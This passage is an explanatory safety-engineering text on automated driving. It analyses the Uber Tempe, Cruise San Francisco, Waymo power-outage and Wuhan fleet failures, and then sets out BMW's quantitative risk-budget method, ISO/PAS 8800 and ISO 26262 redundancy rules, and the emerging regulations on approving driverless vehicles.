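Waymo's result for 2021 to 2024 is also an average over many software versions, so it does not show changes over time. It excludes the freeways on which the company has since begun to drive. It also excludes errors that did not end in a collision, so the crash rate would be the same if Waymo's cars had illegally passed more school buses without hitting anyone.

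To attribute an improvement to a particular measure, a company would have to compare drives with and without it. It could record every intervention by the monitor and simulate what would have happened without it, as Terrosi and colleagues did with their replayed drives. It could also install an update in randomly chosen cars first and compare them with the rest in the same weeks and on the same streets. Operators have the data for both comparisons, but the crash reports and mileage that outside researchers can see do not include the near misses that a monitor or an agent prevented.

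## Accident and outage investigations: how the safety layers failed

A detailed reconstruction of a crash can prove that a particular sequence of failures can turn an error into harm, but not how often this happens, because investigators study the drives that ended badly and not the many others on which the same safety layers worked.

### Tempe, March 2018: a pedestrian with a changing label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The road was dry and lit, and the system reported no sensor failure. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system interpreted the woman in the seconds before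 the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
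| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The first AI error came 5.6 seconds before impact, when the system labelled the woman as a vehicle from about 107 m away. A wrong label alone need not have caused a crash, since a car should avoid vehicles and bicycles too. But each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not calculate how fast she was crossing. Instead, it assumed a typical path for the new label, with a vehicle or bicycle continuing along its lane and an unknown object staying where it was. The system therefore never predicted that she would walk across the road.

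Uber could have anticipated that someone would cross outside a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to expect such crossings. But the software did not assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road, so it could predict a crossing only from the movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It expected the operator to intervene during the delay, but the car gave no warning when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and started a plan to slow down gradually.

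The recorded speeds can be used to estimate how much this design increased the impact speed. The car was about 22 m from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. According to tests by the Tempe police, it could brake at about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in just under 21 m once the brakes responded. If they took 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39. Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up.

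Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have served as a separate safety layer, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17 of them, braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

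Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The test car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. It seldom reviewed the videos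 of its operators, although its few reviews had found 18 people breaking its phone rules.

People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber had restricted its own emergency braking and disabled Volvo's, relying on the operator to compensate. When the operator was inattentive, the car had no effective protection, even though no component shared by the two braking systems and the operator had failed.

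Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with these changes:

- The software keeps an object's previous positions when its label changes and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- The car brakes without the one-second delay, even if it can only reduce the impact speed.
- Braking force can build up four times as fast.
- Uber's radars use a different frequency, so Volvo's emergency braking can stay active.
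- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software starts braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoids the woman. This is good evidence that the changes fix this particular failure, but weak evidence of how the software would handle scenes the engineers had not studied. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result does not show how the software would behave at 45 mph, the earlier limit.

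Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA make the then-voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory for developers and evaluate each submission. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review a developer's safety plan before permitting tests.

### San Francisco, October 2023: a fallback that caused injury

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise (2024) released the investigation reports it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

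| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −4.8 | The paths that the Cruise car predicts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the lane next to the Cruise car |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
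| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A monitor detects a wheel-speed discrepancy and triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

The planning software checked the predicted paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path, so it did not consider that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian. The first clear AI error came after the Nissan hit her, when the Cruise car lost track of her. It was no longer tracking her when it eventually braked for an occupied space in front of it.

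Investigators disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that this may have been impossible even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but that seems inconsistent with its own figures. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 m from where it later hit her. Even after a one-second delay, it could have stopped within about 14 m by braking at 5 m/s². Exponent's conclusion is more convincing for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman points out that the industry often promises faster reactions than a person's.

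The car then moved again for three reasons:

1. The collision detector used the latest tracking data to determine where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was visible to the lidar sensors it relied on, so it placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.
2. Cruise's software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
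3. The car was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.

The car would probably have stayed where it was if either the impact location or the map had been correct. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects.

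Other layers had information that could have stopped the car. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. It had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so they had no chance to prevent the movement. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving again.

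The monitor that finally stopped the car was meant to detect malfunctions, not trapped people. It reacted because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. Without it, the car might have dragged the trapped woman for up to 100 feet. The wheel-speed data were useful because they did not depend on the perception system, which had lost track of her. However, the monitor triggered only after the car had been moving for four seconds, and it might not have triggered if her body had not affected a wheel.

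The formula for remaining risk in the theory of safety monitors leaves out this kind of harm. It covers fallbacks that fail to prevent the original harm and fallbacks triggered by a false alarm. In this case the collision alarm was correct and the car had already stopped, but the fallback caused further injury. Developers therefore have to consider what could be under or next to the car before it moves, as well as whether it can reach the roadside. A car that waits for approval to move would block a lane for a while after a minor side impact, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone.

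California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing the pull-over manoeuvre. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. NHTSA opened an investigation, and a safety recall followed. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

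Cruise was also slow to gather information from its remote staff. A remote operator had seen the car pulling over within seconds of the impact, but Cruise's reviewers did not interview the remote staff until 10 and 12 October. Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise consult remote staff early after future accidents, use trained investigators and have a safety officer or senior engineer approve every accident report.

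This was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the true injury rate runs from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. The rate of dragging is less certain, because it also depends on the misjudged impact and the map error. A developer could learn more by simulating thousands of collisions with the pedestrian in different positions and counting how often the car moves off with someone underneath.

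### San Francisco, December 2025: too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

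This failure involved delayed responses from remote staff rather than a missed object. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that choice. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. The power cut also caused a spike in requests, which led to a backlog and delayed responses. Waymo acknowledges that these delays contributed to congestion on already overcrowded streets.

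The staffing figures Waymo gave two months later help to show how such a backlog forms. If 70 agents each took 30 seconds per request, they could answer 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, cars would usually wait only briefly. At 200 a minute, 600 requests would be waiting after ten minutes, and a car sending a new one would wait more than four minutes for an answer. The request rates and handling time are invented, and the 70 agents also serve other cities, but at any remote assistance centre, waiting times rise steeply beyond some request rate. The stationary cars can then block other robotaxis, which may also need help.

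The figure of 7,000 successful crossings does not show how reliable the cars were, because it leaves out the signals where cars got stuck. If 1% of attempts had blocked a junction, there would have been about 70 blockages, enough to disrupt a city centre. A useful assessment would need the number of requests, the waiting times and the number of cars that stopped in a traffic lane.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and described the event as an "operational management failure". That is plausible, since each request for confirmation was cautious on its own. But the software and the staffing are hard to separate, because the software's design determines how many people the company needs during a power cut. Waymo could reduce requests by letting cars cross more dark signals without confirmation, but the cars might then make more wrong decisions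 at junctions.

If cellular networks fail, additional agents cannot help a car that has lost its connection to them. The car needs a way to leave the junction by itself, or at least to stop where others can get past. Waymo's explanation centres on the backlog, so it is unclear how many cars stopped because they lost contact.

During the power cut, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It later announced a software update that gives the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. This could help a car recognise that a dark signal is part of a wider problem, so that it needs confirmation less often. The update might not help with other events that make many cars request help at once, such as an earthquake.

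Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, an operator may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. One possible rule would set a maximum waiting time that companies must meet even during a city-wide power cut. Another would require them to withdraw cars before the backlog reaches a set limit.

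### Wuhan, 2026, and stops across a whole fleet

A system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in Wuhan in 2026. The stoppages probably had a common cause, since so many cars are unlikely to develop separate faults at the same time. "System malfunction" could mean a failed central server, a lost network connection or a faulty software or map update. Backup servers would help with a server failure, but not with an error in software that every car runs. Engineers would need to know which component failed and why the cars could not clear the road without it to prevent a repeat.

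The reliability of a single car does not reveal the risk that a whole fleet will stop at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each is stuck on the road for one hour in every 1,000. If the cars fail independently, on average one is stuck at any given time, and there are almost never more than ten. If they all depend on one server that fails for one hour in every 1,000, each car has the same record, but all 1,000 stop together about once every six weeks, which can paralyse the city.

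A stop that is reasonable for one car can therefore be dangerous when many cars do the same. On a street with two lanes in each direction, one stationary robotaxi leaves room for an ambulance to pass, but two side by side may not. The usual comparison between stopping in the lane and pulling over counts the risk of another vehicle hitting the stationary car. It leaves out the harm to a patient, possibly far from the car, who waits longer for an ambulance.

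Robotaxis were obstructing emergency services before these two outages. According to Koopman, Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency responders in San Francisco before the October 2023 crash, and this interference caused tension with the city. In a large power cut, the police and fire services are busier than usual, and more robotaxis are likely to be stationary. Axios points to the same danger in earthquakes, floods and fires.

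Reports about failed fallbacks may omit such events, because a car stopped with its hazard lights on can count as having reached a minimal risk condition even if it is blocking the only route to a fire. Regulators could instead ask how long each car blocked a lane, how many cars were stationary at once and whether emergency vehicles had to turn back. Operators could simulate the whole fleet losing its connection to the remote assistance centre and check whether an ambulance can still cross the city.

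## Justifying the combination of measures against the safety requirements

In the Tempe crash, two braking systems and a human operator together gave no effective protection. A list of safety measures is therefore not evidence that a car is safe, so before release a developer has to show that the measures together meet the safety requirements.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with this task in its clause on architectural and development measures. Architectural measures, such as a second channel or a monitor, change the system around a network. As Hawkins summarises the clause, developers must:

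- define sufficient measures to ensure that the AI components fulfil their safety requirements;
- define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI errors of these components;
- support the effectiveness of the chosen combination with an argument.

More training images of stop signs in fog help a network that detects these signs reach the required detection rate. A map with the positions of stop signs reduces the risk when the network misses one anyway. The argument has to cover how the two measures work together, including what happens at a new stop sign that is missing from the map and hard to see in fog.

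Developers also have to report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. If the network meets its requirements only up to a certain fog density, that team can add another measure or restrict the ODD. Hawkins's summary does not give a numerical threshold for "sufficient". The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), has a separate section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and BMW's method combines both.

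### BMW's risk budget for a partly blocked lane

Werling and colleagues start from the accident record of human drivers and require a positive risk balance, meaning that the system causes fewer injuries per hour than human drivers. In their example, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. The system has to improve on each of these figures by an additional safety factor. All numbers in the example are illustrative and do not describe BMW's product.

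The engineers then list hazardous situations and estimate the risk of each. They can accept a very small risk without taking any measures. For example, a tree might fall into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. If one in ten of these accidents causes a severe injury, there are 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, or 0.4% of the total for human drivers for severe and fatal injuries. If a risk is too high, the engineers either change the product, such as by leaving out automatic lane changes, or set a safety requirement.

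The partly blocked lane needs a safety requirement. In a traffic jam, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes, leaving the obstacle directly in front of the automated car. This situation occurs once in 50 hours. If the automated car does not react, it always hits the obstacle, and one collision in ten is fatal. Without any reaction, the automated car would therefore cause one death every 500 hours on average.

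BMW's example allows one death in a billion hours for this situation, which is a tenth of the human death rate for all situations together. The permitted probability *p* of failing to react follows from

(1/50 per hour) × *p* × (1/10) = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour,

so *p* is 5 in 10 million.

Showing directly that the failure probability is 5 in 10 million per encounter would take roughly 2 million failure-free encounters. A test fleet would need 100 million hours in traffic jams to collect them. A test track with one run every five minutes, day and night, would need 19 years. Even then, this figure would only be the average estimate. Ruling out a higher probability with 95% confidence would take about 6 million failure-free encounters.

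### From three sensor channels to a risk estimate

BMW's solution is to have camera, lidar and radar channels vote, which requires far less test data. This reduction depends on how the channels' errors are related, so much of the method consists of looking for influences that the channels share.

For each channel, the engineers define a performance variable that describes how far the channel deviates from ideal behaviour. In this example, the variable is the distance at which the channel first measures the obstructing car's position and speed accurately enough. Another variable describes how late the brakes take effect.

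The next step is to find out what affects the detection distance. Sensor specialists suggest four factors: the sideways position of the obstructing car, its angle, the automated car's speed and rain. The simplest test plan changes one factor at a time and takes 100 runs, 20 for each of five combinations. A plan that covers all 16 combinations of high and low values, with six runs each, takes only 96.

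In BMW's example, the one-at-a-time plan shows no significant effect of the angle, but the plan with all combinations shows that a car standing at an angle is harder to detect at high speed. Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, so they can check which plan is right. The one-at-a-time plan missed the effect because it varied the angle only at low speed, where the angle makes no difference in the formula.

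A weak influence can still matter if it affects several channels at once. Suppose spray shortens the detection distance of all three sensors by 5%. The loss is small for each sensor, but it occurs in all three at the same time, so voting does not remove it. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend including such influences in the model even if they look unimportant for each channel alone.

The engineers then re-enact the blocked lane 1,000 times on a test track. They choose the speeds, angles and positions at random to match what customers' cars have recorded in traffic. The three channels completely miss the obstructing car in 0, 1 and 2 runs respectively, and the remaining runs show how detection distance varies.

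A Bayesian network connects these results with the rest of the accident. For example, the obstructing vehicle is a car in 72% of cases and a truck in 28%, which affects both its likely position in the lane and its mass. The automated car's own speed affects the detection distance, the braking distance and the collision speed. A computer simulates one encounter as follows:

1. It draws a vehicle type, a position, an angle and a speed.
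2. It draws a detection distance for each channel that fits this situation.
3. It works out when the second channel requests emergency braking.
4. It calculates the collision speed, if there is a collision, and the probability of injury.

Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay, so it needs about 28 m to stop. The camera detects the obstacle at 50 m, the lidar at 22 m and the radar at 15 m. The vote triggers braking at 22 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. A pass-or-fail model would count this as a complete failure, whereas the injury model gives it a lower risk than a collision at 60 km/h.

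### Why the first design was not good enough

In BMW's example, 100,000 simulated encounters give a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 in 100,000 per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is about 1.1 such injuries per million hours. Human drivers cause 0.15 per million hours across all situations, so this one situation carries more than seven times the total permitted risk.

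Complete misses explain little of the excess. If the channels fail independently, at least two of them miss the obstacle altogether in only 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. At least four-fifths of the estimated risk must therefore come from encounters in which late detection delayed the braking, so training the networks to miss fewer cars would not have solved the main problem.

In a sensitivity analysis, which shows how strongly each input affects the result, the car's own speed had the largest effect. At higher speeds, the channels detect the obstacle later and the car needs more distance to stop. More accurate brake control would hardly improve the result.

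The engineers reject two obvious remedies. Faster reactions would require the car to stop filtering out brief detections, which would cause more false braking, and a lower top speed would make the system available too rarely. The fleet data showed that vehicles stop between lanes because traffic in the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the automated car may travel than the traffic beside it. They choose the limit so that the total risk stays within the budget. The paper gives no risk estimate for the corrected design, but the example shows that a simple driving rule can address a risk that remains despite three types of sensor.

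After release, the company has to check whether the estimate was right. In another example from the paper, a team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If incidents cluster on a particular stretch of road, the company switches the system off there.

### ASIL decomposition and BMW's objection

ISO 26262 accounts for redundancy through ASIL decomposition, which allows developers to build each of two redundant elements to a lower ASIL than that of the safety requirement they share. For example, two ASIL B elements can together fulfil an ASIL D requirement. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must fulfil the original requirement by itself.

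A limit on steering force fits this rule well because two independent programs can each enforce the whole limit. If one has a software fault, the other still prevents a violent steering movement. BMW's three sensor channels do not qualify because each sometimes misses an obstacle, so all three keep the original ASIL B. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard, because a software fault in one channel cannot by itself cause or prevent emergency braking.

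The rule is well justified because when the camera misses the car, the lidar and radar must both work, so a software fault in either makes the vote fail. The effect depends on how common such faults are. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles, independently of the others. The vote then fails about 3 times in a million. If software faults disable each channel in a further 1 in 100,000 encounters, the vote fails only 2% more often, but at a further 1 in 1,000 it fails four times as often.

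A developer who knew that software faults were rare enough could therefore justify a lower ASIL. But Werling and colleagues acknowledge that there is no broadly accepted statistical method for measuring software reliability. They suggest that a revised standard could set out the necessary assumptions and allow a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact.

Werling and colleagues also want ISO 26262 to state the acceptable risk explicitly. That risk is only implicit in the table that assigns an ASIL to each hazard, and the table doesn't account for how many hazards a product has. If one car has 100 hazards and another has ten, all with the same risk, every hazard receives the same ASIL although the first car is ten times as dangerous. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 links its integrity levels to ranges of failure probability and lets developers set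 the acceptable risk separately. Werling and colleagues propose the same for cars.

### A short safety case

A safety case connects such calculations with the other evidence. Hawkins builds one step by step for the traffic-sign network, with claims about its requirements, data, training and test results. This safety case covers only AI errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that engineers deal with hardware and conventional software faults elsewhere. A safety case for one network is therefore only part of the safety case for the car.

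The table outlines a safety case for the blocked lane. Its main claim is that the car causes at most one death per billion hours by hitting a vehicle that partly blocks its lane.

| Measure | Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors and training data | The channels rarely miss or detect late together | 1,000 runs on a test track | Too few runs to reveal rare joint failures |
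| Two-out-of-three vote | One wrong channel neither prevents nor triggers braking | Code analysis; tests that execute every line and branch | All channels use the same lane estimate |
| Limit on the speed difference to the next lane | Late detections seldom lead to severe collisions | Simulation with measured detection distances | Vehicles may also block a lane when traffic beside it is fast |
| Driver takeover or automatic stop in extreme weather | The car does not continue in weather that disables its sensors | Tests of weather detection and fallback | The car may recognise the weather too late |
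| Field monitoring | The company finds and limits problems that the analysis missed | Records of every minimal risk manoeuvre | An error that triggers no manoeuvre may leave no record |

A reviewer can test such a case by assuming that one of the doubts is justified. For example, if the shared lane estimate placed the obstacle in the wrong lane in 1 of 100,000 encounters, the car would fail 20 times as often as the budget permits, however well the sensors worked.

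Different pieces of evidence can also share a source of error. The simulation uses detection distances from the same track runs that support the claim about the channels. If the dummy car on the track is easier to detect than real cars, the sensor results will look too good and the simulated risk too low. Recordings from real traffic would help reveal such an error, even if there were too few to prove the failure probability.

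### Are the numbers too precise?

The permitted failure probability of 5 in 10 million is a rough estimate. If the blocked lane is twice as common as the fleet data suggest, and collisions are twice as likely to be fatal as assumed, it falls to 1.25 in 10 million. The simulation's 19% margin of error accounts only for random variation in the sample of 100,000 encounters. Drawing 100 times as many would reduce the margin to about 2% without making the model more realistic.

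The model also leaves much of the variation in detection distance unexplained, about half in an example for one sensor, and treats it as independent noise. If some of this noise comes from a cause that affects all three sensors, such as dirt on the car, the simulation underestimates how often several channels detect an obstacle late. The engineers can check this by comparing the unexplained errors of the three channels in the same track runs. Rare joint misses are harder to check, as Butler and Finelli's argument about life-critical software implies.

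Small mistakes in the inputs can greatly change the calculated reliability. The paper lists the channels' estimated failure probabilities as about 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, but its formula gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. Entering the misprinted figures in the voting formula would make the vote look 100 times more reliable.

Werling and colleagues reply that even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative ones. Their example supports this, because the first design exceeded the total budget by so much that moderate errors in the inputs would not have changed the decision to improve it. A result just below the budget would be much less convincing. They also warn that cautious assumptions do not always produce a cautious result, so adding a safety margin to every input does not replace checking the model.

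### What about situations that nobody listed?

Adding up the risks of known situations omits the unknown ones. Suppose the car always collides in a situation nobody has listed, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the situation occurs once per 100 million hours, it causes one death per billion hours, as much as BMW's example allows for the blocked lane. A test fleet driving a million hours would have only a 1% chance of encountering it.

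Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that guarantees a complete list. They reduce the problem by listing what the car might do wrong, regardless of the cause. The entry "The car does not brake for a stationary vehicle" covers failures caused by rain, an unusual trailer or a software fault. This approach helps less with unknown kinds of harm than with unknown causes. For instance, a list of ways to hit a pedestrian would not have included the Cruise car dragging a woman while it pulled over.

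A narrow ODD also helps, because a system that operates only in motorway traffic jams encounters far fewer kinds of situation than a robotaxi in a city. A robotaxi's safety case has to rely more on general protections, such as braking for any object in the car's path, even one the car cannot classify, and on a company that responds quickly to surprises.

### Does the evidence survive an update?

Retraining weakens earlier test results. In BMW's method, engineers therefore record the raw sensor data and the true positions of objects on the track, then run each new version on the recordings so that they do not have to repeat the drives.

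Other parts of the evidence remain valid for different lengths of time. A software update does not change how deadly a collision is at a given speed, but it may change how often the car meets a dangerous situation, for instance if the new version keeps a different distance from the vehicle ahead. Recordings contain only what the old sensors detected from the path the car took, so a new sensor or a different driving style requires new tests. A new network also requires another test of the monitor that supervises it, as Terrosi and colleagues' experiment showed.

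Repeatedly testing new versions of a network on the same recordings can also let one pass by chance. Suppose every version misses 3 in 1,000 obstacles. Each then has a 5% chance of passing a test of 1,000 runs without a miss. If a company tries 20 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, although none has improved. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping validation data separate from development data and restricting developers' access to it. A company should also report how many versions it tested before one passed, and regularly replace some of the recordings.

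### How much redundancy is enough?

Ferreira and Fallahi propose a way to decide which parts of a Level 4 car are unnecessary. They reject any design that fails a safety requirement, then rank the rest by cost. They check safety separately for each direction around the car, because good sensors at the rear do not make up for poor detection in front.

In their model car, removing parts achieved very little. The rear camera was the only part the car could do without, and only under some of the rules for when it should stop after a fault. None of the 612 cases in which they removed two parts passed the check. Rearranging the sensors worked better. They turned sensors in another direction, or removed one sensor and transferred some of its function to another of the same type. Of the 192 cases with such a transfer, 130 passed.

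Removing the rear lidar and transferring half of its function to the front lidar saved the most, reducing the lifetime cost by 5.5%. The saving never fell below 0.7% across 5,000 variations of the cost assumptions. However, the car had to stop, instead of continuing with reduced ability, after four of five kinds of sensor fault. Because the inputs are invented, this does not show that a real car could do without its rear lidar.

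The model also covers only physical faults, such as a failed radar. A sensor that seems unnecessary under every hardware fault may still be the only one that can correct a particular AI error. For example, a rear camera may be the only sensor that can recognise the flashing lights of an approaching ambulance. Developers could extend the method by treating AI errors as additional faults, such as all camera networks missing pedestrians in low sun. They would then remove a part only if the car still passed the check.

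Adding redundancy can also increase risk, since an additional sensor may cause needless braking throughout the drive. Werling and colleagues therefore compare measures by their effect on the total risk. Reducing the risk from the most dangerous situation by 10% may help more than reducing the risk from a harmless one by 90%. On this view, a car has enough redundancy when the total risk, including false alarms, is within the risk budget and the remaining doubts are too small to change that conclusion.

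### What the law requires as proof

The UN rules of June 2026 require a broad body of evidence. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must:

- operate an audited safety management system for the whole life of the automated driving system;
- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible;
- support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials in real traffic;
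- monitor and report performance after release, and equip the vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

Manufacturers have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A calculation like BMW's can support this proof, but because the rules rely less on fixed limits, manufacturers also have to justify the risk they accept.

The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This requirement can be stricter than a comparison with average drivers. If careless driving caused half of the ten deaths in BMW's example, a careful driver would cause five, and BMW's additional safety factor would have to be at least two.

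The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, under which the United States, Canada and China voted, has no mutual recognition. UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so manufacturers cannot obtain approval under it.

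The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. Manufacturers must document their safety concept and have their safety management system audited, and authorities can run tests to check the claims. As adopted in 2022, the regulation sets an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This is ten times the human death rate in BMW's example, which covers only motorway traffic jams, so a single limit for all kinds of driving could be far too lenient for some of them.

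In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves much of the detail about the necessary evidence to later regulations.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with federal safety standards. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country must implement the global regulation through its own rulemaking, so the UN vote alone does not require US manufacturers to submit a safety case. States can add conditions, such as California's permits for driverless cars. Much of the federal scrutiny comes after release, when NHTSA uses crash reports and other evidence to investigate possible defects, as it did with Waymo's school bus violations.
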